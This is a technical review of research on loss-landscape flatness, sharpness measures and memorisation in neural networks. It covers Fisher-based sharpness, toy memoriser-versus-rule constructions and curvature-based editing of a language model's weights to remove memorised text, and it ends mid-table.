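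*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) adapts the measure to convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, where calculating it directly takes too much computation. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) use it in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* to study grokking, where the role of flatness is disputed.

### Sharpness relative to the Fisher information

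*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as Tr(G⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian and G is the Fisher information. Rescaling the weights changes G and H in the same way, so the two changes cancel and the sharpness value stays the same.

Defining sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher information matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss, has two problems. First, G has no inverse in a ReLU network. Rescaling the weights between layers doesn't change the predictions, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero. Second, G equals H when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Even if G had an inverse, G⁻¹H would then be the identity matrix, and every such minimum would have the same sharpness, equal to the number of weights.

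In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal entries of G and H, and add a small damping constant to G to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. They acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately unaffected by rescaling. In the one-unit network with a damping constant of 0.01, the rescaling lowers the sharpness from 1.98 to 1.50.

Ahmed and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and another on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with three batch sizes and three random seeds for each. The second-to-last column shows the first measure divided by the second.

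| Data and batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Trace | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 485 | 98.5% |
| Digits, 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 499 | 98.1% |
| Digits, 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 499 | 97.7% |
| Photographs, 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 429 | 77.3% |
| Photographs, 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 468 | 80.3% |
| Photographs, 512 | 802,797 | 1,658.8 | 484 | 76.6% |

Sharper networks were slightly less accurate on the digits, but on the photographs the network with intermediate sharpness did best. The ratio of Ahmed and colleagues' measure to the trace is nearly constant, so both measures rank the networks identically. These results therefore don't support their conclusion that their measure tracks generalisation in ways that the trace does not. The Fisher information should shrink along with the trace as a network becomes more confident, so the constant ratio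 may mean that the damping constant outweighed the Fisher information.

Varying the learning rate gave a clearer exception. On the photographs, the highest rate produced the lowest Fisher-based sharpness, 95,287, and the worst accuracy, 60.9%. A rate ten times lower produced a sharpness of 386,314 and an accuracy of 80.7%. Ahmed and colleagues explain that training at the highest rate was too unstable to converge.

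Their generalisation bound does not settle the question either. As printed, it has sharpness in the denominator, so it improves as sharpness increases, which is the opposite of what they conclude from it.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes symmetries before measuring flatness by treating all weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point. Miyagawa then argues from flatness to smoothness (the output changes slowly as the input changes), and from smoothness to generalisation.

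### Can curvature be a cause?

Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026) that correcting the measure does not solve the underlying problem. If rescaling can raise the curvature of any minimum a hundredfold without changing any prediction, he argues, then curvature "cannot be the cause of anything". In his view, a flat minimum is just one with a short description, and the length of a description depends on the encoding.

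Bennett's alternative is a property of what the network does, which he first called weakness. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) renames it freedom and defines it using a vocabulary, a finite set of distinctions that the learner can make. A statement is any set of these distinctions that can hold together, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain it. The fewer distinctions a statement includes, the more ways there are to add to it. Bennett proves, within this framework, that the weakest of the rules that fit the training task is the most likely to remain correct when the task expands.

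If a system can produce k outputs in some context, it could narrow itself to any non-empty subset of them, which gives a count of 2ᵏ − 1. The count is 1 for a system with one permitted output and 7 for a system with three. Counts from different contexts multiply.

Rescaling the weights does not change weakness, but changing the vocabulary can. Suppose one system can answer "red" or "blue" and another can answer only "green". The first scores 3 and the second scores 1. If the vocabulary distinguishes three shades of green and the second system can produce all of them, it scores 7 and the ranking reverses. Bennett ties the vocabulary to the distinctions a particular learner can physically make, which would in principle settle which vocabulary to use. For an image classifier, though, a researcher still has to decide what to count, so the score depends partly on that choice.

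One reply to the argument about causes is that curvature can influence which function training reaches, because training acts on the weights, even though rescaling shows that a network's function does not determine its curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, for instance, the limit of 20 on the top eigenvalue lets gradient descent stay at the one-unit network with a trace of 2 but not at the version with a trace of 100.01, although the two make identical predictions. In a larger network, where different minima compute different functions, the same limit could affect which function the network learns. Someone who believes in flat minima can therefore restrict the claim to minima that training finds, excluding those that can only be constructed.

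Even with this restriction, the measurement problem remains. When gradient descent takes very small steps in the one-unit network, w² and a² change by equal amounts, so their difference c keeps its initial value. The final trace is √(c² + 4). A run that starts with c = 0 ends with a trace of 2, and one that starts with c = 10 ends with about 10.2, yet both learn the same function. Differences in trace between trained networks can therefore come from their starting weights alone.

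Bennett's experiments offer modest support for weakness. Across 100 networks with the same architecture and training, weakness had a correlation with generalisation of 0.374 on handwritten digits and 0.384 on pictures of clothing. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.226 on the digits. If both figures refer to the same measure of generalisation, the negative sign means that sharper networks did worse, as the flat-minimum explanation predicts. Squaring the digit correlations suggests that weakness accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the networks' ranking, and sharpness for only about 5%.

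Bennett also reports that an accuracy advantage for large-batch training on the digits shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. He argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data cannot be a cause, but a real cause could behave this way. With enough data, nearly every solution that fits the training set generalises well, which leaves little for flatness to explain. The penalty in the PAC-Bayes bound also shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so in theory the effect should be smaller in larger data sets.

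### Batch sizes and larger surveys

Most of the early evidence that flat minima generalise better was correlational. In 2017, Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues reported that large-batch training tended to end in sharp minima and small-batch training in flatter ones that generalised better. Their measure was worst-case sharpness divided by one plus the loss, so the rescaling objection applies to it. Batch size could also affect generalisation independently of sharpness.

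In a large 2020 study, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared many possible predictors of generalisation. According to Petzka and colleagues, measures based on flatness correlated with generalisation more strongly in that study than weight norms, measures of how confidently networks separate the classes, or measures of how training proceeded.

However, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) later found in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that sharpness often failed to track generalisation. In several cases, sharper models consistently made fewer errors on data that differed from the training data. They also used a simple model to show that the right measure of sharpness depends heavily on the data, and said this dependence is poorly understood for realistic data.

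### Regularised networks at sharper minima

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, asked whether sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling avoid the problem. They trained three common image-recognition architectures, ResNet-18, VGG19 and a vision transformer, on the CIFAR photographs and on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images. They trained some networks without extra techniques and others with weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or SAM. Each comparison used networks started from the same random seeds.

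One study measured sharpness in three ways: relative flatness, the Fisher–Rao norm, and the average change in loss over 100 small random changes to the weights. Its regularised networks often sat at sharper minima than the unregularised ones and still generalised better. They also tended to be more robust to corrupted images and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. An earlier workshop paper, *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration* (Mason-Williams et al., 2024), found the same pattern for calibration.

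The pattern within each group differed from the pattern in the combined data. Among 240 minima of ResNet-18 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10, flatter minima had smaller generalisation gaps when the networks were trained without regularisation, but not when they were trained with both augmentation and SAM. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose plain networks with sharpness 1 and 2 have gaps of 10 and 12 points, while regularised networks with sharpness 3 and 4 both have gaps of 5. The flatter plain network has the smaller gap of the two, but the regularised networks are sharper than both and have smaller gaps still.

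Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the function the network learned. In a simpler experiment, they moved two classes of points closer together, which required a more precise boundary between them. Networks became sharper even when they classified every new point correctly. A network can therefore be sharp because its task requires precision, without having memorised anything.

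Another possible explanation for the results on photographs is that plain networks look flatter than regularised ones only because they usually fit their training data more confidently. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A training loss of 0.01 corresponds to p = 0.99 and a curvature of 0.0099. A loss of 0.0001 corresponds to p = 0.9999 and a curvature of 0.0001, about a hundred times lower. Comparing networks with the same training loss would remove much of this effect.

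The result for SAM may also depend on the size of the weight changes. The test used random changes 200 times smaller than the distance SAM uses in training. A network's loss could change little at the larger distance and still curve steeply very close to the minimum.

Sharpness may indicate how compressed a network's internal features are, rather than how well the network generalises. Chen et al. (2026), in *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Neural Representations*, found that sharpness correlated with this compression in feedforward, convolutional and transformer networks. They suggest that this explains the conflicting results on sharpness and test accuracy, because compression may help on one task and not on another.

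### More data, smaller minima

More training data reliably improves test accuracy, but in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that it also led to sharper minima. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, then measured the size of the low-loss region around each network, using only the loss on the 1% sample. All three networks had almost no loss on those 600 examples. The network trained on only those examples had by far the largest low-loss region, and so the flattest minimum, but the worst test accuracy. The network trained on the full set had a much smaller region and the best accuracy.

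Fan and colleagues estimate volume by starting at a minimum and moving in a straight line in a random direction until training loss exceeds 0.1. They repeat this for 500 directions, scaling the changes to the size of the weights in each part of the network, and average rⁿ, where r is the distance travelled and n is the number of weights. The method avoids the infinite volumes that rescaling creates because it counts only points reachable in a straight line from the minimum.

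The estimate is very rough. With 100,000 weights, increasing r by 1% multiplies rⁿ by about 10⁴³², so nearly all of the estimate comes from the longest of the 500 distances. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between networks are larger than the errors. For the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, random changes to the low-data networks could go further than any change to the networks trained on all the data. The results were also similar with only 50 directions.

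On several image data sets, volume fell as a power law with training set size, across three orders of magnitude. Training on a given data set usually produced a network with a larger volume, measured on that data set, than networks trained on more data. The exceptions were a data set of points arranged in a spiral and a modular arithmetic task, where networks trained on more data could have the larger volume.

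These results rule out the claim that a flatter minimum always generalises better, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that flatter minima generalise better among networks trained on the same data. When Fan and colleagues kept the data set fixed and varied the batch size, networks whose minima had larger volumes were more accurate, much as Keskar and colleagues had found.

Under the PAC-Bayes bound, a smaller region can also accompany better performance when there is more data. With 600 examples, a divergence of 500 from the prior gives a penalty of about 0.65. That is worse than the 0.22 in the earlier example, where the divergence was ten times larger but there were 50,000 examples. The penalty depends on how much information the weights contain relative to the number of examples they have to fit.

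Fan and colleagues took 6,000 digits and 5,000 photographs, added extra examples with incorrect labels, and trained networks to fit everything. They measured volume on only the original, correctly labelled examples. Networks that had also fitted wrong labels generalised worse and almost always had smaller volumes. The drop in volume was noticeable even when the wrong labels added only about 3% to the data, and it was larger than the drop from a similar increase in correct data. A network can often predict a correct label from what it has already learned, but it has to store an arbitrary one separately.

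## Why would a circuit tolerate weight changes that break a memorised answer?

An answer stored separately is not necessarily fragile. In some networks small enough to analyse by hand, a memorised answer is exactly as robust to weight changes as a general rule. Its robustness depends on how the network stores its answers and on the kind of weight change.

### Neurons that cancel each other out

The clearest support for this mechanism comes from Liu and colleagues' task of filling in a hidden bracket. If a six-bracket sentence has two visible opening brackets and three visible closing ones, the hidden bracket must be an opening one. The network is a one-layer transformer. Its attention step takes a weighted average of the brackets' codes, and a layer of ReLU neurons without biases converts that average to +1 for an opening bracket or −1 for a closing one.

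In the counting solution, one of the two neurons responds to a surplus of closing brackets and the other to a surplus of opening ones, so exactly one is active on any sentence. In the random-feature solution, many neurons are active at once, some raising the output and others lowering it.

This cancellation makes the random-feature solution sharp. If the loss is half the squared error, the trace at zero loss is the average squared length of the output's gradient. A neuron with activation a and outgoing weight v contributes va to the output. If its input has length 1, it adds a² + v² to the squared gradient. For a given va, this sum is smallest when a and v have the same size, where it equals 2|va|. One such neuron contributing +1 adds 2. Two such neurons contributing +10 and −9 produce the same output but add 20 + 18 = 38, so small random noise in every weight raises the loss 19 times as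 much.

Ten balanced neurons contributing +0.1 each add only 2 in total. Spreading an answer over many neurons doesn't raise this total as long as they all push in the same direction. The random-feature solution is also distributed, but its neurons push against each other.

Liu and colleagues prove that the trace reaches its minimum only when the neurons are balanced, no two active neurons push in opposite directions, and attention weights every bracket equally. Equal attention lowers the trace by shortening the neurons' input. This input is an average, which has length 1 if all the attention is on one bracket but 0.41 if it is spread evenly over six.

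Their theorem applies to networks with at least two neurons and sentences of at least six brackets. It covers any network that has the smallest possible trace among those with zero loss on the hidden-bracket task. The network's features are frozen, and only its outgoing weights are retrained on n examples of a new task. The new task is to measure the surplus of one kind of bracket in random sentences that need not balance. If retraining picks the smallest outgoing weights that fit the examples, the network makes no errors on new sentences, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The flattest networks contain only counting neurons, so retraining only has to find the right scale for each kind of surplus.

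The theorem's stated probability is slightly too high, because the examples must include both kinds of surplus. With six brackets and 20 examples, the chance of missing one kind is about 0.04%, compared with the theorem's 0.0001%. More importantly, the theorem covers only exact minima of the trace in this small architecture, and does not show that training finds them. The trace also penalises cancellation, but a network can memorise without cancellation by giving each training example its own neuron.

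### One neuron per example

Harwani compares a network of that kind with the four-neuron circuit that multiplies the first two of d signs. Both networks have biases, and a number r sets the scale of their weights.

In the memoriser, the neuron for a training list has incoming weights equal to r times that list, a bias of −r(d − 1), and an outgoing weight of y/r, where y is the right answer. On its own list, the weighted sum is rd, so the activation is rd − r(d − 1) = r and the output is y. Any other list differs in at least one place, so its weighted sum is at most r(d − 2). Adding the bias gives −r or less, so the neuron outputs zero.

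Each of the four neurons in the rule network responds to one combination of the first two signs. Its incoming weights are r times those two signs and zero for the rest of the list. Its bias is −r, and its outgoing weight is the product of the two signs divided by r. The neuron's activation is 2r − r = r when a list's first two signs match its combination, and zero otherwise.

So on every training example, each network has exactly one active neuron, with activation r and an outgoing weight of size 1/r. The output's gradient has three parts:

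- The outgoing weight contributes r² to the squared length.
- The d incoming weights contribute d/r².
- The bias contributes 1/r².

The total is r² + (d + 1)/r² for every example in either network, so Harwani's calculation shows that the traces are equal at every r. Wen and colleagues had already shown that both kinds of network can reach the lowest possible trace.

With ten signs, 200 training examples and r = 1, the trace is 12, because each answer passes through 12 weights and a small change to any of them shifts the output by the same amount. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.05 to every weight raises the expected loss by about 0.015 in both networks.

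| | Memoriser | Rule network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 200 | 4 |
| Trace | 12 | 12 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.06 | about 1 |
| Squared weight norm | 18,400 | 16 |
| Directions with any curvature | 200 | 36 |

The rule network has the larger top eigenvalue because its examples share gradient directions, so their contributions to the curvature add up. In the memoriser, each example has a private direction with curvature 12/200 = 0.06. In the rule network, about 50 examples share each neuron if the four patterns are equally frequent. For those 50 examples, the gradient components for the outgoing weight, the bias and the two relevant inputs always point the same way, with a combined squared length of 4. A quarter of the examples share this direction, so its curvature is about 1. The other eight inputs vary at random, and each adds a direction with curvature of about 0.25. Summed over the four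 neurons, the curvature is about 4 × 1 + 32 × 0.25 = 12.

The rule network is about 17 times sharper than the memoriser, as measured by the top eigenvalue. A worst-case weight change of a small, fixed size therefore raises the rule network's loss more than the memoriser's.

A larger family of networks makes this equality of traces less surprising. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) describes networks with one neuron for each pattern of the first C signs. The rule network is the case C = 2. For a given r, the trace is the same for every C. With ten signs and C = 10, the network is a complete lookup table with 1,024 neurons, and it is right on every possible list. Deleting the neurons for lists outside the training set leaves the memoriser. Those neurons never fire on a training example, so deleting them ruins generalisation without changing the training loss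 or its trace.

Chang and Khanna argue that curvature shared between examples can help during training. If something pushes the weights along a shared direction, the gradients from many examples push them back. With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent halves an error along a direction with curvature 1 in about 7 steps, but takes about 115 steps when the curvature is 0.06. In Chang and Khanna's experiments, networks with smaller C returned to the solution faster. A shared circuit's sharpness can therefore help it recover quickly from damage, but only while training continues.

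They also conclude that sharing neurons makes a solution more stable under training with small batches. In the networks above, sharing makes no difference when each step uses one example. Whether or not the examples share neurons, each step shrinks the distance from the solution if the learning rate is below 2/12 and increases it if the rate is higher.

### Small weights separate the two networks

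The clear difference in the table is the norm, so Harwani argues that weight decay, not flatness, favours the rule. The size of this difference depends on the construction. Harwani's memoriser has large biases because each neuron is silent on every other possible list, although it only needs to be silent on the other training lists.

Suppose there are 30 signs and 100 training lists, and each list agrees with its closest match in 22 places. At r = 1, Harwani's memoriser has a squared norm of 87,200, whereas a more efficient one needs only about 188. The rule network's squared norm is still 16, so it is smaller than the memoriser's by a factor of about 12 instead of more than 5,000.

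The traces are equal only when both networks have the same r, and weight decay would adjust r separately in each. In the example with ten signs, the memoriser's norm is smallest when r² is about 0.10, where its trace is about 105. The rule network's norm is smallest when r² is about 0.58, where its trace is about 20. A network that generalises could therefore be flatter simply because training kept its weights small.

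### Can a neuron respond to only one example?

The bracket theorem and Harwani's counterexample do not conflict, because the bracket network has no biases. Without a bias, a neuron that is active on an input must be inactive when all the input's signs are reversed. Both versions occur in the bracket task, so a neuron cannot respond to only one sentence.

When inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, a neuron without a bias fires on at least a quarter of all possible lists, unless all its weights are zero. If one input with a non-zero weight varies while the others stay fixed, at most one of its two signs makes the weighted sum zero, so the sum is zero for at most half of all lists. By symmetry, it is positive for half of the rest. Such a neuron therefore fires on many inputs or none, which fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that all the flattest networks without biases generalise when there is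 enough data.

Networks with biases can develop near-private neurons in ordinary training. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, trained a two-layer ReLU network on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. A large learning rate kept the top eigenvalue near 2.2. The network stayed within this limit by developing neurons that had large weights but each fired on at most about 10% of the data. Its mean squared error against the true function was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, so it had largely memorised the noise. A network trained with weight decay and a much smaller learning rate had an error of 0.055. The two runs differ in both settings, so they do not isolate the effect of either.

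How much curvature private neurons add also depends on the data. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network can memorise any labels for distinct points on a sphere while keeping the curvature of the loss very low. For 200 points of length 1 with labels of +1 or −1, and no bias on the output, the top eigenvalue need not exceed 3/200 = 0.015. This is possible because a flat cut can separate any one point on a sphere from the rest. Vectors of +1s and −1s with the same number of entries all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere too.

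Points crowded along a few lines are harder to separate. The same paper compares noisy data from a sphere in 50 dimensions with noisy data from 20 lines in the same space. On the sphere, most neurons fired on less than 10% of the examples and the error was 1.02, about the level of the noise. On the lines, many neurons fired on 10% to 40% of the examples and the error was 0.07. Low curvature does push a network towards shared features when the data make single examples hard to isolate.

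### Memories packed into a small space

A language model would also waste most of its capacity if it reserved a neuron for every text it had memorised, as Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They studied toy networks that compress 10,000 inputs into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. When a network compressed the inputs into two numbers and had few training examples, it placed the examples at the corners of a regular polygon. With thousands of examples, it placed five of the underlying features at the corners of a pentagon and mostly ignored the other features.

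A polygon with many corners requires precise weights. In the simplest version, each example switches on a single input, and the network must output 1 for that input and 0 for every other. It compares the stored point with every corner by multiplying their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. If the corners are at distance ρ from the centre, the correct corner scores ρ² and its neighbours score ρ² cos(360°/k), where k is the number of corners. The bias can separate them only if the gap is at least 1:

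ρ²(1 − cos(360°/k)) ≥ 1.

ρ² must be at least 1.45 with five corners and at least 45.8 with 30. With 30 corners and the smallest allowed ρ², the output of 1 is the sum of a score of 45.8 and a bias of −44.8. If the stored point is 1% too short, the score falls by 0.46, which cuts the output by almost half. With five corners, the same error cuts the output by only about 1.4%.

Henighan and colleagues note that such a network could memorise any number of suitable examples if its numbers had unlimited precision. In their experiments, the stored points moved outwards as the number of examples grew to about 30, and then moved back in. Memorised answers can be fragile in this setting because large quantities have to offset each other exactly, much as they do in the bracket task. The same arithmetic would apply to 30 general features, so the fragility comes from crowding rather than from memorisation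 itself. Memorisation tends to cause crowding because the number of things to store grows with the number of examples.

### Copies protect against some kinds of damage

A distributed solution seems likely to tolerate weight changes better. We can test this by replacing one neuron with m copies and dividing their incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases by √m. Each copy has 1/√m of the original activation and 1/√m of the original outgoing weight, so it contributes 1/m of the original output, and the m copies together compute the same function as the original neuron.

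The trace doesn't change, because there are m copies and the squared gradient for each is 1/m of the original. Noise disturbs more weights, which exactly offsets the lower sensitivity of each. The top eigenvalue and the weight norm also stay the same. Liu and colleagues use a similar form of copying to turn a small network into a larger one with the same function and trace, so they can compare models of different sizes.

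Copying does help when a neuron fails completely, because losing one of m copies removes only 1/m of the output. The table shows the effect of deleting one neuron from the networks trained on 200 examples. All four versions have a trace of 12.

| Network | Total neurons | Copies of each | Examples affected | Share of output lost | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 200 | 1 | 1 | all | 0.0025 |
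| Rule | 4 | 1 | 50 | all | 0.125 |
| Memoriser | 800 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.00016 |
| Rule | 800 | 200 | 50 | 1/200 | 0.000003 |

Without copies, deleting a neuron from the rule network is 50 times as harmful as deleting one from the memoriser. When both networks have 800 neurons, it is about one-fiftieth as harmful. Copying also helps the memoriser, but its neurons are divided among 200 separate answers, while the rule network's are divided among only four cases. A shared circuit therefore leaves more room for redundancy in a network of fixed size, although it is not inherently redundant.

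Copies also help if the errors are proportional to the weights, as can happen when storing the weights with fewer digits. Each copy has smaller weights and therefore smaller errors. If the errors are independent, m copies cut the expected rise in loss by a factor of m. Whether redundancy makes a network robust therefore depends on whether the damage scales with the weights.

These results hold only for small noise. Larger noise can switch on neurons that should be silent, and the original memoriser has 199 such neurons on any training example, compared with three in the rule network. Copying makes this problem start at lower noise, because each copy's activation is closer to zero.

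### Flat directions from discarded details

The 2022 blog post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* makes a different case for shared circuits. It counts the directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss, and ignores how steep the other directions are.

Fitting one training example places one constraint on the weights. A network with N weights and k examples therefore usually has at least N − k independent directions in which the weights can move, at least slightly, without changing its answers on those examples. It has more if the output's gradients for different examples are linearly dependent, because some constraints then overlap. With squared error and zero loss, the loss curves in as many independent directions as there are independent gradients.

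Discarding information can make the gradients for different inputs overlap. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, every later layer also computes the same activations for both, so their gradients for all later weights are identical. The gradients can differ only for earlier weights, and the earlier the network discards the difference between the inputs, the fewer of those weights there are.

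The rule network's first layer gives the same output for all lists with the same first two signs, while the memoriser's keeps every training list separate. Adding 196 permanently silent neurons to the rule network makes the comparison fair by giving both networks 2,400 weights. The memoriser then has 200 curved directions and 2,200 flat ones, while the rule network has 36 curved directions and 2,364 flat ones. Both have the same total curvature, but the rule network's is concentrated in fewer directions.

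This affects the volume of the low-loss region. In both networks the learning coefficient λ, measured on the training set, is half the number of curved directions, so it is 100 for the memoriser and 18 for the rule network. Multiplying the difference by ln 200 gives the rule network an advantage of about 434 nats. Including the curvature terms this approximation omits reduces the advantage to about 175 nats, because the rule network's curved directions are steeper. Its low-loss region is still far larger, even before accounting for its smaller weights.

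It is less clear that training favours solutions with more flat directions. The post reports that in networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, neither the number of flat directions nor the complexity of the circuit predicted well which solution training found. In further small experiments, adding surplus weights made training less likely to find a solution with extra flat directions, yet the resulting networks generalised more consistently. A commenter also objected that linearly dependent gradients need not come from discarded information, since repeating a training example produces them in any network.

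### Which versions of the claim hold

A relational circuit isn't always more tolerant of small random noise in every weight than memorised answers are. The two can be equally tolerant, and a worst-case change can harm the circuit more. The circuit is more tolerant when the memorised answers depend on large contributions cancelling, or on many items sharing a small space. It also has the advantage in terms of volume in weight space, and when neurons are lost, provided it has enough copies. Which of these applies to a trained network depends on how that network stores its memories, which can't be determined from the Hessian trace alone.

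## When the weights of trained models are disturbed, do memorised answers fail first?

Memorised answers in trained models fail first when researchers delete the weight directions in which the average loss curves least. But the flat-minimum explanation requires that they fail first when every weight changes slightly at random. Nobody appears to have tested that directly, and the closest experiments do not settle the question.

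### The curvature around a single example

Researchers often say that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, but much of the evidence comes from changing the input, not the weights. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, held an image classifier's weights fixed and measured how the loss on each training image curved as its pixels changed. They did this repeatedly throughout training and averaged the results.

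The images with the highest curvature were mostly mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. When Garg and colleagues mislabelled 1% of a set of handwritten digits, a mislabelled digit almost always had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one. When they mislabelled 10% of a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, the mislabelled image had the higher curvature in about 84% of pairs of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image. The curvature scores also closely matched an independent measure of memorisation, which required training thousands of networks with and without particular images.

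Averaging curvature over training matters because curvature eventually falls. Once a network is nearly certain of its answers, small changes to an image hardly affect the loss. Even so, the most memorised photographs had above-average curvature at every stage. For image generators, however, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the curvature around an individual training image did not reflect how often the model copied it.

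Merullo and colleagues cite the work on pixels and note that it concerns inputs, but they consider the distinction unimportant for their argument. The distinction matters for the claim that circuits tolerate weight changes, because changing the weights in later layers can have effects that no change to the pixels reproduces. For a single image, a change to the pixels is equivalent only to some change in the first layer's weights.

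In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a nine-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% of the labels wrong. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they then switched off neurons until the prediction changed. At each step they chose the neuron that mattered most to that image and least to a random batch of others. In most layers, a "neuron" here means a whole channel, a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image.

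Changing a prediction required removing 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, so memorised labels depended on fewer neurons. Removing the neurons behind a mislabelled image also did less harm to predictions on the rest of the training set than removing those behind a correctly labelled one. But the experiment targeted whole neurons, so it doesn't measure tolerance to small random changes in the weights.

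### Finding the flattest parts of a weight matrix

If each memorised example depends on its own weight directions, those directions look flat in the average loss, while directions shared by many examples stay steep, as in the earlier two-layer calculation. Merullo and colleagues write that the directions that are sharp for individual examples largely cancel out across examples. "Dilute" would be more accurate, because Fisher information curvature is never negative and so cannot cancel.

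Merullo and colleagues used this reversal to edit language models' MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Each block contains several weight matrices, and they edited each matrix W as follows.

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each position, record the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to its outputs. The "right answers" used for the loss are drawn from the model's own predictions.
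2. Average the products aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and the products ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both. If G has an eigenvector uᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ, and A has an eigenvector vⱼ with eigenvalue μⱼ, then uᵢvⱼᵀ is a possible component of W with estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ.
4. Write W as the sum of Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over all pairs, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the remaining coefficients to zero.

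Step 3 estimates curvature with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). The gradient of the loss with respect to W is gaᵀ, so the exact Fisher information is an average of products that involve both g and a. K-FAC averages the g terms and the a terms separately and then multiplies the results, which is exact if the activations and gradients are independent. This saves much memory. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights, so its Fisher information has a trillion entries, whereas A and G have a million each.

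Suppose G has eigenvalues 5 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1. The first accounts for two-thirds of the total, so a rule that keeps 60% of the curvature deletes the other three. The rule ignores the coefficients Cᵢⱼ, so it can delete components that make up a large part of the matrix.

The main experiments used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and public training text. Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of three neighbouring layers and kept 60% of the curvature. The edit needs no list of memorised text, but they used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

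### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues tested verbatim recall by giving the model 64 tokens from its training text and checking whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. On passages they had not used to choose the settings, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, where the model had to supply only the last eight tokens, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

Ordinary text suffered less. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. That is an increase in loss of about 0.18 per token, so the edited and original models are not a matched-loss comparison. Other abilities declined by very different amounts:

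| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One school-level word problem from the GSM8K dataset shows how the edited model failed at mathematics. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

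Some arithmetic tasks did worse than the table suggests. Accuracy on a set of multi-step calculations fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, about 40% of the original score, but accuracy on evaluating true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

Part of the contrast between recitation and other tasks comes from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with an independent probability of 95%, it will reproduce eight tokens without error about 66% of the time, but 48 tokens only about 9% of the time. But the edited model's attempts at the 48-token passages differed from the originals by about 70% of their length on average, which is far more than one wrong token per passage. An early mistake can also throw off everything after it.

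It is unclear how much the result depends on curvature, because a simpler edit had almost the same effect as the curvature-based one. Singular value decomposition also splits a weight matrix into components, but ranks them by size, without using any data. Deleting the small components cut recall to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may partly coincide, but they did not test this directly. The curvature-based edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights, where it cut recall of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

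Editing by curvature also worked better in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with 10% of the labels wrong. They edited its first and last MLP blocks and kept 75% of the curvature.

| | Before | Curvature-based edit | Simpler edit |
|---|---|---|---|
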